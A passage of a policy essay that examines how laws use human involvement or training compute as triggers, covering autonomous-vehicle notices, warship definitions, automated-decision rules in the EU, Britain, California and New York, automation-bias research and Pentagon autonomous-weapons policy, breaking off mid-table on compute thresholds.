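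Under the resulting statute, a police officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer (Public.Law, *Vehicle Code section 38752*). The provision could not operate until the DMV wrote regulations, which it announced on April 28, 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The notices became available on July 1, about nine months after the San Bruno stop. The manufacturer must forward each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous (California DMV, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

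A notice carries no fine, unlike a ticket, and creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. Land Line reported in 2024 that critics complained AB 1777 did not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to pass it on. The regulations partly address this complaint. A company that forwards a notice late can lose its permit, and the DMV told reporters it would investigate each case and could restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that cannot fix the problem (The Washington Times (2026)).

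This arrangement may serve road safety better than tickets would. A fine teaches only one driver, but every car in a fleet may repeat the same mistake until engineers change the software, and the DMV can insist on that change. Its weaknesses are that the company under investigation supplies the evidence against itself and may pay nothing for a minor violation, while a human who makes the same U-turn pays each time. Texas took a more direct approach in 2017 by making the owner of the automated driving system the "operator" under traffic law.

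California has since used tools that do not depend on a driver. The April regulations let the DMV limit a fleet's size, speed or location, and in November the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents, as Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. A new law, SB 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 when robotaxis block emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

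The gap in traffic law was fairly short-lived. Everyone could see the empty driver's seat, the police publicized the gap themselves, and the companies needed state permits to operate. Few users of automated systems operate under these conditions.

### Warships without crews

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the 1982 treaty that governs most uses of the oceans, also includes human involvement in its definition of a warship. Under Article 29, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, bear its external marks, sail under the command of a commissioned officer, and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". An uncrewed patrol vessel easily meets the first two conditions, and a commissioned officer might command it from shore, but the crew requirement is harder to meet.

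The legal rights of a navy's uncrewed boats depend heavily on whether they count as warships. Warships have immunity from other states' jurisdiction and may stop ships suspected of piracy. Uncrewed boats that are not warships could still have some of these rights, because the treaty also gives immunity to government ships on noncommercial service and lets states authorize other government vessels to board suspected pirates. But they could not attack or capture enemy vessels in wartime, because the customary law of naval warfare allows only warships to do so.

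The wording about crews dates from a 1907 Hague convention on converting merchant ships into warships. States had agreed in 1856 to abolish privateering, in which private crews attacked enemy shipping for profit, and they did not want converted ships to revive it. They wanted violence at sea to come only from people who answer to a state, and the crew requirement is a proxy for that. If uniformed sailors steer an uncrewed boat from a base, they are under the same discipline as they would be on deck, and saying that they man it is only a modest stretch. If the boat selects and attacks targets by itself, there is no crew to discipline, and the officer who launched it has to bear all the responsibility.

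Meeting the treaty's definition mostly brings a navy privileges, so a navy that buys uncrewed boats will want to read "manned" broadly. Under the War Powers Resolution, the executive gains by reading "introduced" narrowly. An official could argue, without legal contradiction, that a remote crew mans a ship under the treaty but has not been introduced into hostilities under the statute.

Governments have not yet had to decide whether a craft without a crew can be a warship. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater glider, a small uncrewed research craft, off the Philippines. The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", demanded its return, and got it back within days. Neither government had to address whether the glider was a warship, because a vessel can have immunity without being one.

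### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Laws on automated decisions usually work the other way round and apply when no person makes the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, people can generally ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

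Companies have a reason to add a person because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The article applies if a bank's software rejects an applicant, but the bank can argue that it does not if the software recommends rejection and an employee presses a button. In guidance adopted before the regulation took effect, European data protection authorities wrote that companies cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown their involvement to be more than symbolic.

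Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice considered a version of the problem in which two companies divide the work. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency disclosed only general information, arguing that it merely supplied the score and the bank made the decision. On December 7, 2023, the court rejected that argument in three steps.

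- "Decision" is a broad term, and it can include the calculation of a score.
- SCHUFA produced the score entirely by automated means.
- If a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a contract, the score itself significantly affects the applicant.

So SCHUFA's calculation of the score was already an automated decision, whatever the bank's employee did afterwards. The court worried that the opposite reading would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe the applicant nothing because it did not decide, and the bank would make the decision but could not explain a score it had not calculated.

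The ruling changes the practical question from whether a person took part to how much the result depended on the machine. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. Evidence of how often banks follow the score is much harder to fake than a signature. But "draws strongly" sets no numerical threshold, so one could plausibly argue either way about a lender that departs from the score in one case in ten. The reasoning about a gap is also weaker when a bank calculates its own scores, since the bank then has the information and makes the decision, though its best defense would still be a human reviewer.

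In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would make automated decisions easier to justify when they are part of a contract. The proposed text kept the word "solely".

### The British, Californian and New York tests

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new test, which has applied since February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The new wording makes it clearer than the European wording does that token approval by a person is not enough. But Parliament also loosened the restrictions on solely automated decisions. Companies may now generally automate important decisions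 as long as they inform people and let them contest the result, and the stricter limits remain mainly where sensitive data such as health records are involved. A minister can also make regulations stating that certain kinds of decision do or do not involve people meaningfully, which would let the government narrow the test without a new act.

California's privacy agency wrote a more detailed test. Its regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. A decision falls outside the regulations only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyzes it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until January 1, 2027, to comply, mainly by notifying people and, in many cases, letting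 them opt out.

A second California law, SB 947, covers workplace discipline and dismissal. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30. The law forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision, and the worker must receive a notice and can obtain a description of the data used. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) mentions a $500 civil penalty for a violation and remedies such as reinstatement.

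New York City's Local Law 144, the first of these laws, requires employers that use certain software in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify candidates. The law applies only if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, software meets that test only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors.

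| Law | When it applies | What takes a decision outside it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | A decision rests "solely" on automation | A person takes a real part and does not lean heavily on an automated score | In force since 2018 |
| Britain, 2025 act | No meaningful human involvement | A person takes a meaningful part | In force since February 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | A reviewer with understanding, information and authority | Compliance due January 1, 2027 |
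| California, SB 947 | An employer relies "solely" or "primarily" on a system | The employer relies mainly on something else | Takes effect July 1, 2027 |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | A score outweighs every other factor, or overrules them | Another factor counts at least as much | Enforced since July 2023 |

New York's law does not cover an employer that gives a hiring score and an interview 40 percent of the weight each, but it does if the score gets 41 percent and the interview 39. Few managers assign weights so exactly, and those who do can choose them with the law in mind. The law plainly applies where the score alone decides who gets an interview, but a recruiter who glances at each résumé can still cite a second factor.

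In all three American cases, officials narrowed the trigger while drafting it. The privacy agency's earlier text also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision by serving as a key factor in it. New York's law originally covered most automated hiring tools, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. A spring 2026 draft of SB 947 required an independent human investigation whenever an employer used a system's output to "assist" in a dismissal, according to a California Legislature analysis. In a later analysis, the duty applied only where the employer "primarily relies" on the output.

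Besides lobbying, lawmakers had a legitimate reason to prefer narrower definitions. Nearly every office decision now involves software, so a law that covers anything that assists a person can cover almost everything. California's definition for its own agencies' systems includes tools that "assist or replace" human discretion, and a California State Assembly analysis shows that the text therefore has to exempt spam filters, calculators and databases by name. But the broad definition has an advantage over all the narrower ones because adding a person does not avoid it.

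The line between "solely" and "primarily" is also uncertain. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips pointed out that SB 7, a similar bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, gave no clear guidance on where to draw it. The lower boundary of "primarily" may matter more, since a company that falls below it has no duty to involve anyone.

### What New York's employers disclosed

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) examined compliance with Local Law 144 as a job seeker would see it. Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the disclosures the law requires. They found 18 bias audits, fewer than one for every twenty employers, and 13 notices to candidates.

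The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no automated tool. Others may have used one and decided, rightly or wrongly, that their recruiters had enough discretion to keep it out of scope. The law does not require employers to publish that conclusion. The paper's title is its term for this uncertainty. An employer unsure whether the law applies also has good reason not to publish an audit, because one showing that its software favors men could help someone sue.

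In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state's auditors found 17 potential cases in the same group, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The auditors may have applied the law more strictly than a court would, but the size of the difference still suggests that a legal trigger can be hard to apply consistently.

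The auditors found that the agency struggled most when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the comptroller's summary, which the blog 100percentbronx (2025) reposted. Applicants often do not know that software has screened them, so they cannot complain. The city has promised improvements, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes. Better inspectors would help more with employers that ignore the law than with those that have an arguable view of how much weight a recruiter gave to the software's score.

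### What a reviewer needs

Time is the easiest requirement to check. In 2023 ProPublica's Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, using software that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. Cigna described the system as a way to speed up payments. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' review was nominal.

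A reviewer also needs information that the machine did not supply. According to CDF Labor Law's summary, SB 947 lets the human corroborate a decision with the data behind the output "or other relevant supporting information", so the data alone can be enough. Suppose software flags a warehouse worker for long idle periods. A manager who checks the activity log can confirm that the software added them up correctly, but only someone who asks the worker will learn that a conveyor belt had broken down. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) makes this objection to the law, and it is a good one, although a careful employer could do more than the minimum.

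Competence and authority are harder for an outsider to judge. According to SmarterArticles, a lawyer for Amazon wrote in 2018 that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed anyone automatically, and said supervisors could override the process. Both statements can be true, because supervisors can have the power to override a dismissal without being required to decide on it. If a supervisor does nothing, the dismissal goes ahead, and one who intervenes may have to explain why. Supervisors who must answer for missed productivity targets have further reason not to intervene.

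The record of how often reviewers approve or overrule a machine is informative only when someone also knows how often the machine was wrong. If a reviewer has approved 10,000 outputs in a row, there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the review is nominal, but the machine may have been right each time. A high rate of disagreement does not prove that the review is good either, because people can overrule a machine for bad reasons.

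### Do reviewers catch errors?

Experiments have measured how well people catch automated errors by planting errors and counting how many people find them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80 percent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced fell to about 20 percent and even the most experienced fell to about 45 percent.

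Hiring shows a similar pattern. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates to interview, with or without simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and nonwhite candidates at about equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favored one racial group, participants followed them in around 90 percent of cases. The participants were not professional recruiters and nobody's job was at stake, so the exact figure may not apply at a real company. But the tendency to follow biased recommendations is still a problem for New York's law, which treats a recruiter's independent judgment as a reason not to audit the software for bias.

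Better software may make human review worse, because a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI assistance of varying quality and found that those with better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with worse AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. But where people were better than the AI at a task, the combination tended to do better than either alone. Human review is therefore useful where the person knows or notices something that the software cannot, but it becomes less useful as the software improves, even if employers carry it out in good faith. Human-involvement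 tests are open to this kind of drift as well as to substitution.

### Three hundred cases a day

Suppose a company's software recommends whether to reject benefit claims, and one employee must review 300 recommendations in a seven-hour day, which leaves 84 seconds for each. Assume the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases, or 15 a day. A hurried reviewer might catch 30 percent of those errors and wrongly overturn 2 percent of the correct recommendations. A careful reviewer with ten minutes per case might catch 80 percent and wrongly overturn 1 percent. These rates are invented, though 30 percent is not unduly low given the radiology results.

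| | Hurried review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 15 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overturned, out of 285 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Rate of disagreement with the software | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Wrong decisions at the end of the day | 16.2 | 5.9 |
| Employees needed | 1 | just over 7 |

The hurried reviewer leaves slightly more wrong decisions than the software would have made alone, 16.2 a day compared with 15. Yet this employee overrules the software about ten times a day, and the company could show a regulator those cases as proof of independent judgment. The disagreement rates in the two columns are also too close to show which review is worth having. If the software's error rate later fell to 1 percent, the hurried reviewer would increase the number of mistakes from 3 a day to about 8.

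The columns differ in the share of errors caught, which a company can measure by slipping in cases with known answers. Airport security does something similar when it projects images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice. None of the five laws requires such a test. Companies would rarely volunteer for the better kind of review, because employing seven people to check one program (last row) may remove most of the savings from having it.

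### The case for keeping a human in the test

Defenders of human-involvement tests can accept all of this evidence and reply that catching errors was never the only purpose, and that human review has benefits even when the reviewer is no more accurate than the software. Someone who loses a job can ask a manager for reasons and supply facts that no database contains, such as a sick child or a broken conveyor belt. The manager can also show mercy, or make an exception because the rule seems wrong in this case. If a tribunal later reviews the dismissal, it can question the manager under oath.

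Another, practical argument for requiring a person is that it slows a system down. Software can dismiss 5,000 workers in an afternoon, but a company that needs a named manager to examine and defend each case will probably dismiss fewer, and the managers may tell others what is happening. Even a mediocre reviewer is useful for this. A rule about people also does not become obsolete when engineers replace one kind of model with another, as a rule about a particular technology might.

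Green (2022) responds to these arguments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies assign to them. He argues that requiring it can therefore make a flawed system look legitimate and shift blame from the people who bought the system to the employee who signed. This objection is strong where the law requires only a signature, but weaker against a right to be heard by someone with time and authority, which an agency can provide while also testing the software.

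The best defense therefore supports requiring human review more than it supports exempting decisions that involve a human. If people who lose a loan or a job deserve a hearing, they deserve one whether or not an employee glanced at the file beforehand, and nothing in the argument suggests that the glance should cancel a bias audit. New York's law lets it do so. SB 947 comes closer to what the defense requires, because it calls for human review when an employer relies heavily on a machine. But it lets employers avoid this duty from July 2027 by recording that their managers gave the score only moderate weight. To show otherwise, the state's Labor Commissioner would need the employer's own records of how often managers departed from the score.

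## Human judgment as the test in weapons policy

The American military also uses human involvement to decide how closely to examine an automated system. Its rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. A weapon that selects its own targets may need the Pentagon's most senior review, which involves six approvals from top officials, but a weapon does not need that review if a person selects its targets.

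### Semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. One example is a homing missile that a pilot has locked onto an enemy aircraft. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that its operator can stop before it does unacceptable damage.

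The classification depends largely on what counts as a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. An officer might send out an armed drone that can recognize tanks. If the officer selects a column of six on a screen and the drone attacks those six, it is working as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the officer tells it to patrol a valley and destroy any tank of that model, it is working as an autonomous weapon, even though the drone, the software and perhaps the tanks destroyed are the same.

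The definitions also overlap. A weapon is autonomous because of what it *can* do, but semi-autonomous because of what its users *intend* it to do. A drone that could pick its own targets, but that the Army plans to use only against marked ones, seems to meet both definitions. The directive partly addresses this by requiring review of weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. But the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons refers to how the weapon is "intended to function", so a weapon's category depends partly on what its developers write down.

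Weapons in every category must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. A commander might exercise appropriate judgment by deciding where to release a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target, without seeing the targets.

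There is a good case for the vagueness of the Pentagon's directive. A ship's crew facing twenty incoming missiles cannot approve each interception, while a planner considering a strike on an apartment building may have hours to decide. A single specific rule would be too strict for the ship or too loose for the building. The drawback is that the Pentagon decides what its own directive requires.

### Which weapons need senior review

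| System | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | An operator | No |
| Operator-supervised weapon defending bases, crewed vehicles or drones against equipment | The weapon | No |
| Autonomous weapon using non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment | The weapon | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | The weapon | Yes, twice |
| Cyber tools, mines, and software that is not part of a weapon | Varies | Outside the directive |

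Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Among other things, they check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its operators intended, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission or targets requires a new review. Exempt weapons don't need these approvals, but they still need testing and a legal review.

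The exemption for defensive weapons used to depend on danger to people. The U.S. Department of Defense's earlier text limited it to weapons defending "manned" installations and platforms, and did not allow them to select humans as targets. Exempting these weapons made sense because sailors under missile attack may die if the system waits. The 2023 version also exempts supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, even if nobody is in danger. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

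These weapons are still allowed to attack only "materiel" (equipment), but equipment can have people inside it. For example, an uncrewed patrol boat might fire automatically on approaching speedboats while a distant operator watches and can stop it. Its developers could plausibly argue that it needs no senior review, even though the only people in danger are those on the speedboats.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The general requirement to design for human judgment still applies under a waiver, but the senior officials no longer check that it has been met.

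It is hard to know how much effect the review has. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. Perhaps the Pentagon had built nothing that needed it, or developers had kept their designs within the exempt categories, or the reviews were secret. When activists asked in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Human Rights Watch also wanted to know who decides whether a weapon needs review. The directive calls for developers to document why an exemption applies, and a working group can advise them, but only if they ask. Outsiders faced much the same uncertainty about the missing bias audits in New York.

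The Pentagon does not appear to have revised the directive in 2026. In June, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described it as last updated in 2023, and in late July Tan (2026) was still calling for an update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The activity the directive governs is growing quickly. In June, President Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In December, the Pentagon set deadlines for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

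### Software that proposes targets

Software that only suggests targets to planners is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover it. A weapon with the same functions built in can still count as semi-autonomous, because the definition expressly allows the machine to find, track, identify and prioritize potential targets as long as an operator selects them. The software does not need senior review in either case.

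Yet software can determine most of the result before anyone selects a target. In an invented example, a program scans images of 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It finds 90 of the launchers and wrongly flags only one in 200 of the other vehicles. Its list would contain about 590 vehicles, about 500 of them harmless. Officers would have to reject about five out of every six suggestions to avoid attacking the wrong vehicles, and they would never see the ten launchers that the program missed.

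The program may do worse in a new place. Developers first trained Maven, the Pentagon's main system for analyzing surveillance images, only on images from the Middle East. They had to add satellite images of Ukraine before it was useful there. This account comes from a policy paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The paper also cites press reports that the military used commercial AI, primarily Anthropic's Claude, within Maven during the war with Iran.

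Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners now ask such systems which targets to attack and with what, as well as how to carry out a strike. In ordinary planning, many specialists check one another's work. Clark worries that software may weigh the same factors as the specialists, but that nobody will be able to work out how it reached its answer. An officer who approves the plan has exercised judgment in the directive's sense, but may have little to base it on except the plan itself. The experiments on radiologists and recruiters suggest that many officers would approve what the software proposed.

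### The 2027 defense bill

The House's annual defense authorization bill would bring this software under the Pentagon's policy. Section 1513 in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the secretary of defense a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The revised policies would have to cover AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including planning, target development and the choice of weapons.

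This is a much better trigger than the one in the current directive. Like the "substantially facilitate" wording that California's privacy agency dropped from its rules, it still applies when an officer signs off. The word "intended" is a weakness, because a planner might use a general-purpose chatbot to choose targets even though nobody had acquired it for that.

The duties are weaker than the trigger. The secretary would have to write rules on approval, testing, human intervention and record-keeping, but these need only be "appropriate", "operationally responsive" or "combat-effective". The section sets no minimum level of human involvement, and ongoing operations could continue while the Pentagon rewrote its policy. The neighboring section 1512 is meant to make new AI models available on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of public release, which would leave little time for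 a demanding review. The most useful duty may be a report to Congress every six months through 2032, listing the systems and uses the Pentagon had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee took a different approach, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Its version would put the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it alone. It would also partly define "appropriate levels of human judgment" by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system record how it selected targets. AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it could still help with nuclear targeting. The committee gave much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

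Neither version appears to have become law. The House committee approved its bill on June 4 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), with section 1513 included (the trade journal JED, 2026). The full House passed the bill by 216 to 212 on July 22 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited that version by its bill number.

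### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a more exact test. Congress would require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement when necessary for a mission, if they notified Congress. The rule would exempt defensive systems that must respond without delay.

The group argues that people under time pressure tend to accept whatever a machine recommends. It cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to form even a basic understanding of a situation, and that this understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven. It presents five seconds as a minimum. It accepts that operators also need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine, but claims that none of these can help someone who has no time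 to think.

The five-second minimum is a proxy for judgment. An inspector could check the interval in a weapon's logs, and the requirement could not be interpreted to allow a shorter one. The rule would also make human selection the default and require commanders to justify exceptions. At present, a developer whose autonomous weapon passes senior review does not have to explain again why nobody approves its individual targets.

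The five-second figure is harder to defend. One of the two studies that the group cites for it measured how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the traffic around them. Drivers are looking at familiar objects, while a weapons operator may have to tell a missile launcher from a fuel tanker on a poor image. The group also cites a 2003 case from the Iraq war, in which an American Patriot air defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet after the battery's operator had less than ten seconds to respond. The group concludes that an operator cannot properly assess and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less, which would make five seconds too short.

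After the Tornado's loss, the Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that a person would have to take an additional step before they fired. A second accident occurred in the same war when a tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare, and the system attacked automatically. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot. This lack of understanding, rather than a shortage of time, led to the accident, though a longer window might have given someone a chance to notice.

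The Patriot would probably also be exempt, because it is a defensive system that often has to react within seconds. The proposal's main examples of failed supervision therefore fall under its own exception. The exception is reasonable, since waiting five seconds may let a missile through, but it means the rule would apply mainly to offensive weapons, for which the group has less evidence.

For those weapons, the rule's effect would depend heavily on details that the proposal leaves open. One is whether the weapon holds fire or attacks if the operator doesn't respond within the five-second window. The group writes that the rule would make autonomous functions semi-autonomous, which implies that the weapon must wait for approval. But it also describes the window as preserving "some possibility of intervention", which would fit a weapon that attacks by default. Congress would also have to decide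 whether windows can overlap. If ten targets appear together and all ten windows run at once, the operator has half a second for each.

Even with separate windows, one person could approve 720 targets in an hour. An officer who spent five seconds on each of the 590 vehicles in the earlier example would approve or reject them all in about 49 minutes, after only a glance at each. The minimum would rule out the fastest approvals, like those at Cigna, but it would not require anyone to look at the evidence.

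The rule might not cover those 590 decisions. It applies before "autonomous" lethal engagement, and under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator clicks on each target. A developer could therefore add a person and avoid the minimum time, which was supposed to make that person's role meaningful. Congress could fix this by applying the minimum time to any target that software recommends.

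Commanders would presumably seek waivers for missions in which a drone loses contact with its operator and cannot request approval. The group regards this situation as the strongest military case for autonomy, but also as the one where mistakes are most dangerous, because nobody can call the weapon back. Notice to Congress would at least create a record, which would be worth having if each notice covered one operation, but much less useful if a commander could waive the rule for a whole war.

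The group's other proposal may achieve more, because it would show whether the software is likely to be right, which a delay cannot do. Before the Pentagon awarded a contract, an AI system would have to meet standards for reliability and oversight. Its developer would document the training data, the known failures and the uses it was unsuitable for.

### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Many governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross want a binding treaty. The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control". The United States has preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment"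 and has argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient.

In a review of the 2023 directive, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic named ten countries that were investing heavily in military AI and had consistently resisted negotiating a treaty. They included the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the United Kingdom. China has nonetheless supported a ban in principle, but only on weapons that have several features at once, including being impossible to stop after launch. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban on these terms would change very little.

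In November 2025, more than 150 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for the experts in Geneva to finish drafting the elements of an agreement, with a view to future negotiations. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. The experts' mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026. No treaty specific to autonomous weapons is in force, and a new one would bind only the countries that joined it.

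### Controlling a strike and controlling a campaign

The directive, the five-second window and the Geneva talks all concern a person's control over the use of a weapon, whereas the War Powers Resolution concerns a legislature's control over the decision to fight. A country can have either kind of control, both or neither, though public debate often merges the two.

| | The legislature approved the campaign | The legislature did not approve it |
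|---|---|---|
| A person selects each target | American air strikes in Afghanistan after 2001 | The boat strikes since 2025 |
| The weapon selects its targets | American sea mines off Japan in 1945 | Jensen's hypothetical autonomous sentries |

As far as is publicly known, officers have ordered each of the 74 strikes on boats, so the campaign would pass a test of human control over each strike. Giving every officer an hour to decide would not change that result. Congress, however, has authorized none of the strikes. By contrast, no sailor chose which ships the mines off Japan sank, but Congress had declared that war.

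Operator control and legislative control address different concerns. An operator can notice that a truck is full of children, and a court can later hold that operator responsible. Legislators cannot check targets, but only they, and not the operator, can decide whether the country should be at war. Even if operators made seventy-four decisions to fire, each with care, this would not mean that Congress had decided to fight.

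Human control of strikes gives a legislature some indirect help. As with dismissals at work, needing people slows a campaign and leaves witnesses. Officers can also refuse an unlawful order. These checks are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't replace a vote, and they are much weaker if a few people can approve hundreds of targets an hour.

Senate Democrats blocked the 2027 defense bill in July because of the Iran war, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. In the House, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said that by backing any defense measure, "we are de facto supporting this war with no end in sight". They objected to the war, but blocking the bill also held up its rules on how software may choose targets. If those rules pass, Congress will learn more about the systems that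 help plan a war but gain no additional power to stop one.

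## Training compute as the test in AI law

Several newer AI laws apply to a model if its developer used more than a set amount of computation to train it, whether or not a person takes part in each decision. A company therefore cannot avoid coverage by paying someone to sign off on the model's output. But training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models without using more of it.

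### Why lawmakers chose compute

A large planned training run can serve as an early warning, provided that more compute generally produces more capable models, because a developer knows in advance how much compute it will use. Regulating dangerous abilities themselves would be more direct, as Belfield (2024) acknowledges in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, but test results come too late if somebody has already misused or stolen the model.

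Good evidence supports that premise, within limits. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, presents data on 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly went with better prediction of text. Compute is less closely linked to useful skills. It helps predict a model's average performance over many tasks, but does not reliably predict performance on any particular one. That matters because the lawmakers worry mostly about particular tasks, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power company's network.

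Compute thresholds also tend to leave out universities and small startups, because a training run large enough to cross one is expensive. Belfield expected only a few companies to train such models, once or twice a year each, and expected compliance to cost them a small fraction of what they spent on training.

Erben and colleagues add that the measure is hard to cheat, because a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model. This is true if everything else stays the same, but most of the later trouble comes from other factors that changed.

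### The thresholds and their duties

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Main duties | Status |
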